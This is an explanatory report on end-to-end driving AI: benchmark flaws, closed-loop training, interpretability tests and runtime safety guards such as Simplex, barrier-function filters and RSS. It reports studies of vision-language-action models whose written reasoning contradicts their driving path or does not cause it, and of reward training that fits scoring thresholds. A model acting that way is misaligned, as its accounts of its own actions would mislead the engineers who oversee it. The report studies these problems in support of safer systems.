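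The test software can also do some of the driving. In *Comfortably Stuck*, a study from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller often overrides a model's steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while that of VAD, a similar model, barely changed. The controller had been correcting drift that a closed-loop test is supposed to reveal. In the same study, a program that ignores its sensors and drives towards the next route point at a constant 5 metres per second scored 48.6.

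Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the correlation between the two was 0.97. Ten routes are too few to rank models precisely, but blind driving came within five points of two well-known planners, so the benchmark can't support fine distinctions between planners.

Even a correctly scored test overestimates a policy if it repeats the training scenarios. In *Fail2Drive*, the share of routes that the seven learned models completed without an infraction was on average 22.8% lower on altered routes than on the unaltered ones.

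### Can scale and closed-loop training fix this?

Developers can reasonably answer much of this evidence by pointing out that most of these models are small by industry standards and learned largely by imitation, and that CARLA reuses a limited set of objects and scenarios. A network trained on only one kind of roadworks has little chance to learn what roadworks have in common. Tesla's policy has been trained on far more kinds, and Elluswamy and Kendall both argue that networks learn to generalise from varied data. Developers can then use reinforcement learning in simulation to train the network to recover from its own mistakes.

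Some evidence supports the argument about scale. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, a Waymo team found that open-loop error and closed-loop failure rates follow a power law as data and computation increase within one family of models, so each tenfold increase cuts failures by the same factor. Waymo has a commercial interest in the finding, and the relationship does not hold across different designs. A power law also means that the last improvements require far more data. If ten times the data halved the failure rate, for instance, reducing failures to a tenth would take about 2,000 times the data.

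Closed-loop training has stronger support. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a correction that acts only when the original policy is heading for trouble but can still recover. In simulations of 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of real drives, the correction reduced safety incidents by 48%. The theoretical guarantee assumes that software can identify exactly which situations are recoverable, but in practice neural networks estimate this. Gao and colleagues' results also support closed-loop training, although they used a method based on DAgger instead of reinforcement learning.

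Those gains may not carry over to other tests. Lao Siji averages 0.907 in AlpaSim, where it trained, compared with 0.331 for WA-JEPA. On HUGSIM, where it didn't train, Lao Siji scores 0.460 and WA-JEPA 0.461. The two simulators score driving differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a nearly threefold lead in AlpaSim and a tie on HUGSIM suggest that much of the improvement is specific to AlpaSim. Lao Siji also relies on a hand-written rule that limits its speed behind other vehicles. Without that rule, the number of zero scores rises from 35 to 103, mostly because of front collisions.

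Closed-loop training deals most directly with compounding error, because the policy practises recovering from its own mistakes. It can also expose some false cues. A policy that waits for the brake light before braking will crash in the simulator, and reinforcement learning will penalise it. But a policy that avoids only cones will go unpenalised until the simulator includes an obstacle without cones. Likewise, more varied data rule out more of the policies that happen to fit, but only for the kinds of variation the data contain. Guan and colleagues add that training on rewards can raise benchmark scores by fitting the policy to the scoring thresholds, in which case the benchmark is no longer an independent check.

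There is little evidence on large pretrained models. SimLingo is built on one, and its success rate fell by 30.6% on the altered routes, the largest drop of any model that drives from sensor data. But it was trained to drive in CARLA, so this shows only that broad knowledge of images and language doesn't automatically produce broad driving skill. None of these studies tested the policies that Tesla, Wayve or Waymo have on the road, so they don't show how often those policies rely on a false cue.

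### Which of these problems do modular systems share?

Modular systems avoid part of the compounding-error problem if engineers write the planner and controller by hand. A steering rule that turns the car back in proportion to its distance from the lane centre works at distances nobody has recorded. A learned planner has no such rule, even if it gets its input from a separate perception module.

False cues and underspecification can affect any learned component. TransFuser++ and another model, HiP-AD, often predicted that a parked car faced the way parked cars usually face in CARLA, whatever its actual orientation. A separately trained detector could make the same error. Test scores can also be misleading for modular systems because, as Guan and colleagues point out, a detector's accuracy may be only weakly related to how well the car drives.

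PlanT 2.0 is the most useful case for this comparison because it works like the planning stage of a modular car with perfect perception. Its combined score fell by 25% on the altered routes, more than that of any model driving from sensors. The drop comes from learning to plan from examples, not from end-to-end training, since PlanT never processes camera images.

PDMLite-F2D, a hand-written planner with the same perfect information, lost only 1.7%. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle these scenarios, however, so the result shows that the routes are drivable but not that rules generalise. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) criticises rule-based planners because they often fail in complex situations their designers didn't prepare for. Gerstenecker's team could prepare PDMLite-F2D for a blocked road by adding rules, but to fix PlanT they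 would first have to work out that it relied on cones.

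## Can engineers see why a policy acted, or correct one behaviour without disturbing others?

When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones from a roadworks scene, PlanT failed, which showed that it relied on them. This explained why PlanT had changed lanes at the original roadworks, and supported the prediction that it would struggle with other blocked lanes that had no cones. But it didn't give the team a way to correct this habit without changing the rest of PlanT's driving. A tool that helps engineers explain an action may not help them predict the next one or correct it.

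### What a correct display proves

Structured end-to-end systems produce outputs that engineers can inspect, such as boxes around detected objects or an occupancy map. The map divides the surroundings into cells and estimates whether each one is occupied, so it can also show objects that fit none of the network's categories.

Suppose a car brakes late for a pedestrian, and the log shows a correct box around the pedestrian and a filled cell in the right place. The engineer knows that the network detected the pedestrian, but not whether the planner used the detection. The network may compute its boxes on a side branch, while the planner works from the same internal values as that branch but gives little weight to those that concern the pedestrian.

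The engineer could learn more from an intervention test. She replays the scene, deletes the pedestrian from the detector's output to the planner, changes nothing else and compares the two paths. If they are identical, the detection made no difference to this decision. If they differ, the planner may have responded to the missing pedestrian, or to an odd combination of values that never occurred in training. She can check by also deleting something irrelevant, such as a car parked behind the vehicle, which should not change the path.

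In some designs, the architecture alone shows that the model's written reasoning doesn't affect its driving plan. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, excluded OmniDrive from their experiments because its planner doesn't receive the reasoning that the model writes.

### Does the car do what it wrote?

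Written reasoning looks more like an explanation than a box does. Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's successor to Alpamayo-R1, writes a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane" before it generates a path. NVIDIA again trained the model to make the sentence and the path consistent.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked how often they do. They ran the model in the AlpaSim simulator and collected 150 sentences, with their paths, from scenes chosen for variety. They first judged each sentence without looking at the path, counting it as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a reason that supported the manoeuvre. Fifty sentences failed, 43 of them at least partly because the camera images didn't support what they claimed. Of the 75 sentences about keeping to the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only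 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

The team then checked whether the path carried out the manoeuvre stated in each of the 100 reliable sentences. In 26 cases it didn't. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. If mismatches were unrelated to danger, a split this uneven would arise by chance about once in 1,000 samples. One person labelled most of the pairs, and the scenes don't represent ordinary traffic, so the 26% isn't an estimate of how often the model's sentences and paths disagree on the road. Software could still flag some unsafe plans by comparing the two outputs, even if nobody understands the network that produced them.

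Yu and colleagues built such a check by using another AI model as a judge to compare the sentence with the path. The judges they tested often mistook bends in the road for manoeuvres when given only the path's coordinates. In the trash-bin example, the car did nudge left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, but because the lane bent right, the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. When the judges also received the position relative to the lane, the best of them caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, including all seven unsafe ones, and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching pairs. The only judge fast enough to check nearly every plan, at about ten per second, wrongly flagged 22 matching pairs.

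This kind of check cannot catch an unsafe path that matches the accompanying sentence. A match also does not show that the sentence caused the path, since the same camera images could have led to both.

### Does the text move the car?

Researchers can test whether the text a model writes affects its driving by replacing the text and keeping every other input the same. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber did this in the CARLA simulator for *VLADriveBench* (2026). One of the models they tested, ORION, wrote text that agreed with its changes of speed at least 74% of the time in every scenario and distance range. The team took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step on an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 44 centimetres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 43 centimetres, and the word "depicts" repeated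 many times shortened it by 85. The inserted text changed ORION's plan regardless of its meaning, so the high agreement did not prove that the text explained the car's behaviour.

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On the same road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel in two seconds by 35 centimetres, while text about accelerating lengthened it by 8. When Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and kept inserting text describing the road as clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when the model generated its own text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The researchers conclude that designers face a trade-off, because text that influences the car can help explain its actions, but mistakes in that text can also cause driving mistakes. They also say that images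 from the CARLA simulator were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it depend more on the text, so the measured effects are upper bounds.

Manalu and colleagues tested the Alpamayo models on recordings of real drives, in the format the models normally receive. They changed the decision in the model's own text, measured how far the path moved, and subtracted the movement that a harmless paraphrase caused. For Alpamayo 1.5, the largest effect was 64 centimetres on average, about 19% of the effect of blanking every camera. That isn't negligible, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change, but the path evidently depends on much that isn't in the text. For ORION and a fourth model, AutoVLA, deleting the text or replacing it with dots generally had more effect than changing the decision in it.

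The team also erased the object a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which suggests the text depends on the images. But the new path didn't always follow the new text.

Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side its text had stated in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Some of the other 84 may not be real contradictions, because the researchers looked at where the path ended, and a leftward nudge can end on the right on a bend, as in the trash-bin example. But bends may not explain all of the mismatches, since AutoVLA went to its stated side in 66 of 74 scenes from the same collection, by the same measure.

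### Finding and adjusting features inside a network

Engineers can also examine the model's internal values instead of relying on its own account. These values are hard to interpret because a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has values, so each value combines several quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates the quantities by re-expressing the values as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. An engineer might notice that one feature is active whenever a robot closes its gripper. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that researchers test whether the policy uses a feature by steering, which means fixing the feature at a high value while the policy runs.

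In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method that needs no second network. They looked for individual units associated with related words, such as "fast" or "slow". In simulation, a robot arm moved 28% further on average when they forced the "fast" units on than when they forced the "slow" ones on. They then tested a physical arm, with ten runs per setting. Forcing "low" units on made the arm carry a toy at a lower height, but forcing "high" units on made little difference. In the speed test, "slow" units made the proposed movements slower and "fast" units had little effect, but the arm executed only the unsteered actions. The main results cover height and speed but not how often the steered arm still completed its task, so they don't show what else the steering changed. They also warn that a group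 of "slow" units may combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

They pushed each unit by a fixed amount. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes using a feedback controller to vary the push at every step, much as cruise control varies the throttle.

Engineers can steer a policy more precisely if a feature can cover several dimensions, such as a position in space. In an experiment described in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket, then edited two or three features to make it choose another. The robot put the other object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials, compared with 45 of 60 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The main text doesn't specify whether the robot was physical or simulated.

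The same team used a feature to change what a policy learned. They found one that was active when a robot recovered from a failed grasp, used it to locate similar moments in the training data, and retrained the policy so that it did not learn from those moments, which made up 1.38% of the data. They then closed a physical robot's gripper by hand just before it grasped an object. A policy trained on all the data took 3.1 seconds to reopen the gripper, and the retrained one took 12.9 (the paper's table gives these figures, but its text gives 1.9 and 14.3). In 20 ordinary trials, the retrained policy succeeded every time and the other 90% of the time.

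This is good evidence that engineers can target a single behaviour through the data. It also shows that regression tests can miss a serious change, because the policy had become much slower to recover from a failed grasp and still got a perfect score on the ordinary test. A developer who had removed that 1.38% by accident would not have noticed the problem. None of these steering experiments involved a car, and driving in traffic is very different from the simple tasks the robot arms performed.

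### What else changes when engineers correct a policy

A route command is the least invasive way to change what a policy does. It does not change the network's parameters, so the policy still responds to every other command as before. But a command can select only behaviour that training has linked to it. When Häon and colleagues added words such as "slow" to the robot's instructions, this had a weaker effect than steering the network's internal units.

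Engineers who correct a behaviour by adding training data have to measure the side effects. Gao and colleagues' steering corrections, for example, didn't increase openpilot's front collisions, at least in the simulator where it had trained.

Changing the rewards can do more damage. Guan and Li took a policy that was unsafe in 244 of 1,708 simulated scenarios, meaning that it collided or left the drivable area, and retrained all its parameters with reinforcement learning to make it safer. They compared the result with their own method, which freezes the original policy and adds a correction:

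new action = original action + g × correction

The gate g is either 0 or 1. It opens when one network estimates that the original policy won't stay safe and another estimates that a correction could still return the car to safety. It closes once the original policy looks safe again.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired, of 244 | Safe scenarios made unsafe, of 1,464 | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
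| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Retrained with reinforcement learning | 111 | 593 | 726 |
| Original with gated correction | 117 | 13 | 140 |

Retraining repaired almost as many scenarios as the gated correction but tripled the total number of unsafe ones. The comparison is somewhat harsh on retraining, which used only scenarios that the original policy had handled unsafely. Developers often add ordinary driving data, or penalise departures from the original policy, to limit how much retraining worsens other behaviour.

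The gated correction did far less harm. Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but that figure counts only the repairs. With the 13 new failures included, the reduction is 43%. The gate opened in about 85 of the scenarios that had been safe. If the simulator gives the same result each time it runs a scenario, all 13 new failures must be among those 85, so the correction made about 15% of them unsafe. In one scenario counted as repaired, the car avoided a collision by speeding up as it approached a red light, and the count wouldn't show whether it then ran the light.

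Still, with the gate, engineers again have a reason to believe that most behaviour hasn't changed, as they did with hand-written code. Whenever the gate stays closed, the new policy's output is identical to the old one's. Engineers can record when it opens and concentrate their tests on those cases.

Side effects can also appear in abilities that a driving score doesn't measure. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about cause and effect than the general vision-language models they were built from. The paper attributes the variation in these drops to the mix of rewards, not to the models' size or architecture. Yu and colleagues also cite a study of Alpamayo models by Foutter and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning often improved the path while the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

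### Is a partial view enough?

Developers of structured systems such as Waymo's can argue that engineers already see enough. If a pedestrian is missing from the display, they know where to start looking. Yu and colleagues' results support a modest version of this argument, since comparing the text with the path exposed most of the unsafe plans in their sample. A correction doesn't always need an explanation either: Guan and Li repaired 117 scenarios without establishing why the original policy had failed in each one. (Whether reliability can replace explanation altogether is a separate dispute.)

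Critics can answer that these outputs show what the network can report, which may differ from what caused the car to brake. ORION is their best example, because its text matched its actions well even though the meaning of the text had almost no influence on them.

The two sides are partly discussing different tasks, since a display can be good enough for spotting a fault but a poor guide to its cause. How far it can be trusted as an explanation depends on whether the planner also gets information by another route. If a planner receives only the list of objects, engineers can see everything it acted on, but it loses the details that developers removed the modules to preserve. A planner that also receives the network's internal values keeps those details, but the list is then only partial evidence of why it acted. Intervention tests can measure how much the list affects the planner's actions,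 but engineers would have to repeat them after every retraining, and the results would apply only to the kinds of scene tested.

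## Can a simpler program keep a learned policy within safe limits?

A runtime guard is a separate program that compares each action a learned policy proposes with a written limit, and replaces any action that would break the limit. Retraining the policy makes earlier tests of its inner workings out of date, but it need not affect the guard, which checks only the policy's outputs. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that engineers don't have to verify the guard again when the policy changes, and that verifying it doesn't get harder as the policy gets more complex. They add that a guard should increase confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in the policy.

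The guard also needs a much smaller specification than the policy. Nobody can write a complete specification of good driving, but the rule "never hit a stationary object ahead" is easy to turn into a formula.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The best-known design, Simplex, came from the computer scientist Lui Sha. It has four parts:

1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
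2. A monitor predicts where that action would lead.
3. A simple fallback controller, which engineers trust, has a safe action ready.
4. A switching rule decides which of the two actions to carry out.

The monitor can't just check whether the system is safe at the moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor has to check whether the fallback could still prevent a crash. If the fallback is full braking, a car at speed v and distance d from a wall is safe when

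v²/(2b) ≤ d

where b is the braking the car can achieve. Suppose b is 8 m/s², the guard runs ten times a second, and the car is 28 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. The policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². A tenth of a second later the car would be 26.0 metres away at 20.2 m/s and would need 25.5 metres to stop, so the guard allows it. The policy then proposes the same action again. This time the car would end up 24.0 metres away and need 26.0 metres to stop, so the guard rejects the action and brakes. The car stops half a metre from the wall.

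If the car starts in a position from which it can brake safely, the guard prevents it from reaching one from which it can't, whatever action the policy outputs.

For most vehicles, engineers can't describe all the safe positions with one short formula. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the vehicle's current position, as the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System does. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This kind of monitor works the same way whether the controller is a person or a learned policy.

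Simplex works well only if engineers can show that the fallback is safe from a wide range of positions. If they can show it only for a narrow range, the guard has to interrupt the policy early. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) switch between several fallback controllers for a mobile robot to widen that range. They report that their guard kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and when the robot's main controller was a policy trained by imitation.

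### Changing the action as little as possible

In the wall example, the guard switches from gentle acceleration to full braking in a tenth of a second. A safety filter intervenes more gradually by making the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the system safe.

Engineers first define a safety margin h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. For the car and the wall, h = d − v²/(2b), the distance left over after a full stop. The filter then enforces the barrier condition:

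dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. In words, the margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Among the actions u that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal, by minimising

‖u − u_policy‖²

For many vehicles this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve many times a second. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind.

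If α(h) is h multiplied by 1 s⁻¹, the condition limits the car's acceleration to at most b(h/v − 1). The table compares the two designs for a car moving at 20 m/s whose policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s².

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Acceleration with a safety filter | Acceleration with Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | +2 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
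| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

Passengers would prefer the filter, but it interferes much earlier. Researchers disagree about how smooth filters are in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say filters avoid chatter, the rapid back-and-forth that switching can cause, but Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback.

A filter can also fail because no available action meets its safety condition. Suppose rain has reduced the available braking from 8 m/s² to 3 m/s². At 35 metres the filter requires braking at 4 m/s², which the car can't deliver, and a crash is already unavoidable because the car needs 67 metres to stop. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check in advance that some action will always meet the condition, but only for systems with linear equations of motion. The check also requires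 an accurate figure for the available braking.

### How far behind is far enough?

Other cars move, so a guard also has to make assumptions about their drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such assumptions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems and would benefit if regulators adopted its model. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, but the car can still be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it.

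The rule for following another car assumes the worst case. The car ahead brakes hard, and the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes. The minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, b_r is the braking the rear car will at least achieve, and b_f is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

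Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_r is 4 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres before it responds, by which time it is moving at 31 m/s, and then another 120.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 56.25 metres. The gap must be at least

15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 ≈ 79 metres

or 2.6 seconds of driving. If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², its braking distance falls to 60.1 metres and the required gap to about 19 metres, or 0.6 seconds. Changing one assumption reduces the "safe" distance by three quarters.

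Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small will never hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm this for motion along the lane. But the proof holds only if its assumptions do, including those about how hard each car brakes. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a gap of 79 metres is 11 metres too short, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 34 km/h. If a wet road halves the rear car's braking from 8 m/s² to 4, a gap of 19 metres is 60 metres too short.

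More cautious assumptions require longer gaps between cars. If the front car could stop instantly, the required gap would be 135 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that traffic couldn't flow normally at such distances. They want regulators to choose the values, which is reasonable because a proof can't determine how much delay extra caution is worth. But a car that complies fully with RSS can still crash if the car in front brakes harder than the chosen values assume.

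### What existing guards enforce

Waymo's validation layer checks every path that the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer both "AI-based" and "a hard backstop", and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Both descriptions could be accurate for different parts of the layer. A calculation of whether the car can stop in time is a hard limit, provided the measured distance is right, but a neural network's estimate of whether a cyclist is about to turn can't serve as one because it can be wrong in the same ways as the driving model.

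It is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to Waymo, the part of its model that generates the car's paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, one error could affect both the path and the check. Waymo hasn't said in either of its posts which parts of the layer are learned, or how often the layer intervenes or misses a dangerous path.

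openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance system, has a much simpler guard. A small separate processor sits between the computer that runs the network and the car's own electronics. It blocks commands that would turn the wheel too hard or too suddenly, or speed up or slow down too sharply. On some cars the limits are 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking. The guard doesn't use the camera, which makes it easy to check but means that it can't detect a pedestrian. It gives the driver time to react if the policy does something strange, and relies on the driver to notice if the policy does nothing. The braking limit can even make an emergency stop longer. From 30 m/s, a car needs 129 metres to stop at 3.5 m/s², compared with 56 metres at 8, so the driver has to press the pedal.

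The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight software. In 2023, learned policies flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Pilots on board the X-62A could take over at any time, and automatic monitors could return control to them if the aircraft exceeded set flight limits. Like openpilot, this arrangement depends on an attentive person, although test pilots are better trained for that role than most drivers.

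In one fusion project, researchers relied mostly on training to keep a learned policy within safe limits. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a policy trained by reinforcement learning had controlled the 19 magnetic coils that shape the plasma in the TCV tokamak, a fusion device in Lausanne. A conventional controller started each experiment and handed over to the policy at a preset time. During training, the researchers ended simulated runs that crossed the machine's operating limits, which taught the policy to stay within them. This makes violations less likely but, unlike openpilot's processor, doesn't block them at runtime. The consequences of an error also differ from those in a car, because a plasma experiment lasts a couple of seconds and nobody is inside the machine.

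Hu and colleagues report that developers in road trials often let a learned planner choose the manoeuvre and use conventional methods beneath it as a safeguard. The learned planner in such a system never controls the steering directly. A pure end-to-end policy has no such division, so its safeguard has to check the final path or command.

### Where a guard can fail

A guard can stop a car for a pedestrian only if its list of obstacles includes that pedestrian. If the list comes from the policy's own perception, and perception misses someone stepping off the kerb, the guard will allow a path that hits them.

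A guard is much less effective if it fails in the same conditions as the policy. Suppose a policy proposes a fatal path once every million miles, and the guard misses one dangerous path in 100. If the two fail independently, a death occurs once every 100 million miles, which is close to the human rate. Measuring the two failure rates separately would also take far fewer miles than measuring the combined rate. But if half of the policy's fatal proposals happen in low sun that also blinds the guard, a death occurs about once every two million miles. Developers therefore have to show that the failures are independent, which is difficult because joint failures are rare enough to be hard to measure.

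The perception correction that Miao and colleagues tested in simulated cruise control is a partial remedy. It estimates how wrong the perception module might be, then acts as if the most dangerous possibility were true. In the corrected scenarios, it increased the average completion time by only 2.8%. But the estimate comes from another neural network, which can also be wrong.

A guard also needs a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but one that stops in a live motorway lane, as some Teslas have done, may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. An aircraft has to keep flying, so engineers may have it circle in clear airspace. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most guards check for collisions and whether the next manoeuvre is possible, but not whether the car can still complete its journey.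 Such a guard could approve every turn on the way into a closed street that the car can't leave.

Cautious guards intervene when they don't need to. If a guard checks ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, it will brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. The F-16 system's engineers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, they asked pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery on becoming uncomfortable. They used the results to set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash, by which time an alert pilot would have pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Robotaxi passengers can't turn the guard off, but a company that gets complaints about sudden braking has a reason to loosen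 the guard's limits.

Engineers can use a neural network in a guard without having to trust it, as long as the network only proposes escape routes and a simple program checks each one. If the network fails to find a new safe route, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check. But if a network decides whether a route is safe, the guard is only as reliable as that network. The developer then has to show how often the network makes mistakes, which is the same problem that led engineers to add a guard to the policy.

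### Sharing information between the guard and the policy

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tried to make a guard less cautious without making it less safe. Sha, who created Simplex, was on the team. They started from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose guard has its own obstacle detector. This is a conventional program that groups points from a laser scanner. Its designers proved that it detects any obstacle of height y at distance x if

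y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. From this they calculated a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The detector can't tell a pedestrian from a post, but it doesn't need to. Its weakness is that it treats every obstacle in view as if it were in the car's way, and the guard's only response is a full stop.

*Synergistic Simplex* adds a connection in each direction. The guard receives lane boundaries from the policy's network, so it can brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the throttle for one in the next lane and ignore the rest. The guard can also send the planner the limit its plan would break, so the planner can try again before the guard brakes.

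Safety standards normally prohibit a guard from relying on unverified outputs like these lane boundaries. Bansal and colleagues prove that relying on them does no harm if only obstacle detection fails, as long as lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. If both fail, neither guard offers a guarantee, and the new one is riskier than the old. For example, if every fault had a 50% chance of passing to the next component, the car would behave unsafely 50% of the time with the old guard, 62.5% with the new one and 75% with none.

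The proof treats two functions as independent if neither feeds into the other. But in the main experiments both outputs came from TransFuser++, a single end-to-end network with one set of sensors. Low sun or a fault in shared layers could affect both outputs at once, so they might fail together much more often than statistically independent outputs would.

The team tested each design ten times in the CARLA simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the policy's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

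| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the car's lane: routes finished | Obstacle close to the car's lane: routes finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Synergistic Simplex*, with lane information | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Both guards prevented every collision. With an obstacle in the lane, the car finished no routes because the team ended each run once it had braked to a stop. When the obstacle was only near the lane, the car didn't hit it with any design, and lane information prevented most unnecessary stops. Completed runs took about 15 seconds with either guard and 10.5 seconds with the policy alone.

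TransFuser++ can't take a limit from the guard as input, so the team tested that connection separately, using a different planner in the nuPlan simulator. The planner changed lanes in time to finish 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has tested both connections in one car, even in simulation. This difficulty is specific to end-to-end policies. A guard can stop one from outside, but it can't make the policy replan around an obstacle unless the policy's designers built in a way to do so.

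The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work, that lane detection is correct and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb in front of the car. The results are good for parked cars and debris, but Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

### Waymo's case against pure end-to-end systems

Waymo presents its validation layer as a reason to distrust its competitors' designs. Thirumalai claims that pure end-to-end systems do not meet Waymo's safety standard. In support, he told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that people in a car, unlike chatbot users, cannot refresh and try again. Axios named Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end systems.

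Waymo's long driving record gives it a commercial interest in this conclusion. Without figures for the systems it rejected, outsiders can't tell whether those systems were as good as its competitors', or whether Waymo tested them with a guard.

End-to-end developers can answer that Waymo's argument supports adding guards but doesn't count against end-to-end training. A guard works the same way however engineers trained the policy, and Bansal and colleagues' guard stopped an end-to-end network from hitting obstacles in its lane. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Kendall accepts that the architecture has to support a safety case. Developers can also object that a guard brings back the hand-written rules they were trying to avoid. In Elluswamy's example of the deep puddle, a guard that never allowed the car into the oncoming lane would block what might be the safest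 path.

This answer is convincing for training, but less so for a system that outputs only steering and acceleration, because its guard has to find the obstacles and lanes itself. Waymo's guard can use the objects and road layout that its model already produces, and Waymo's cars also have laser scanners and radar. Tesla relies on cameras, so any guard that checks for obstacles would have to use the same images as the policy, and glare that hides a pedestrian from the policy could also hide the pedestrian from the guard.

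## What has happened on public roads?

Glare, fog and dust have contributed to crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. This software steers, brakes and accelerates the car while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The US regulator NHTSA is investigating nine such crashes, one of them fatal.

### Teslas in poor visibility

NHTSA closed the first stage of the investigation in March with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software missed the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected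 it.

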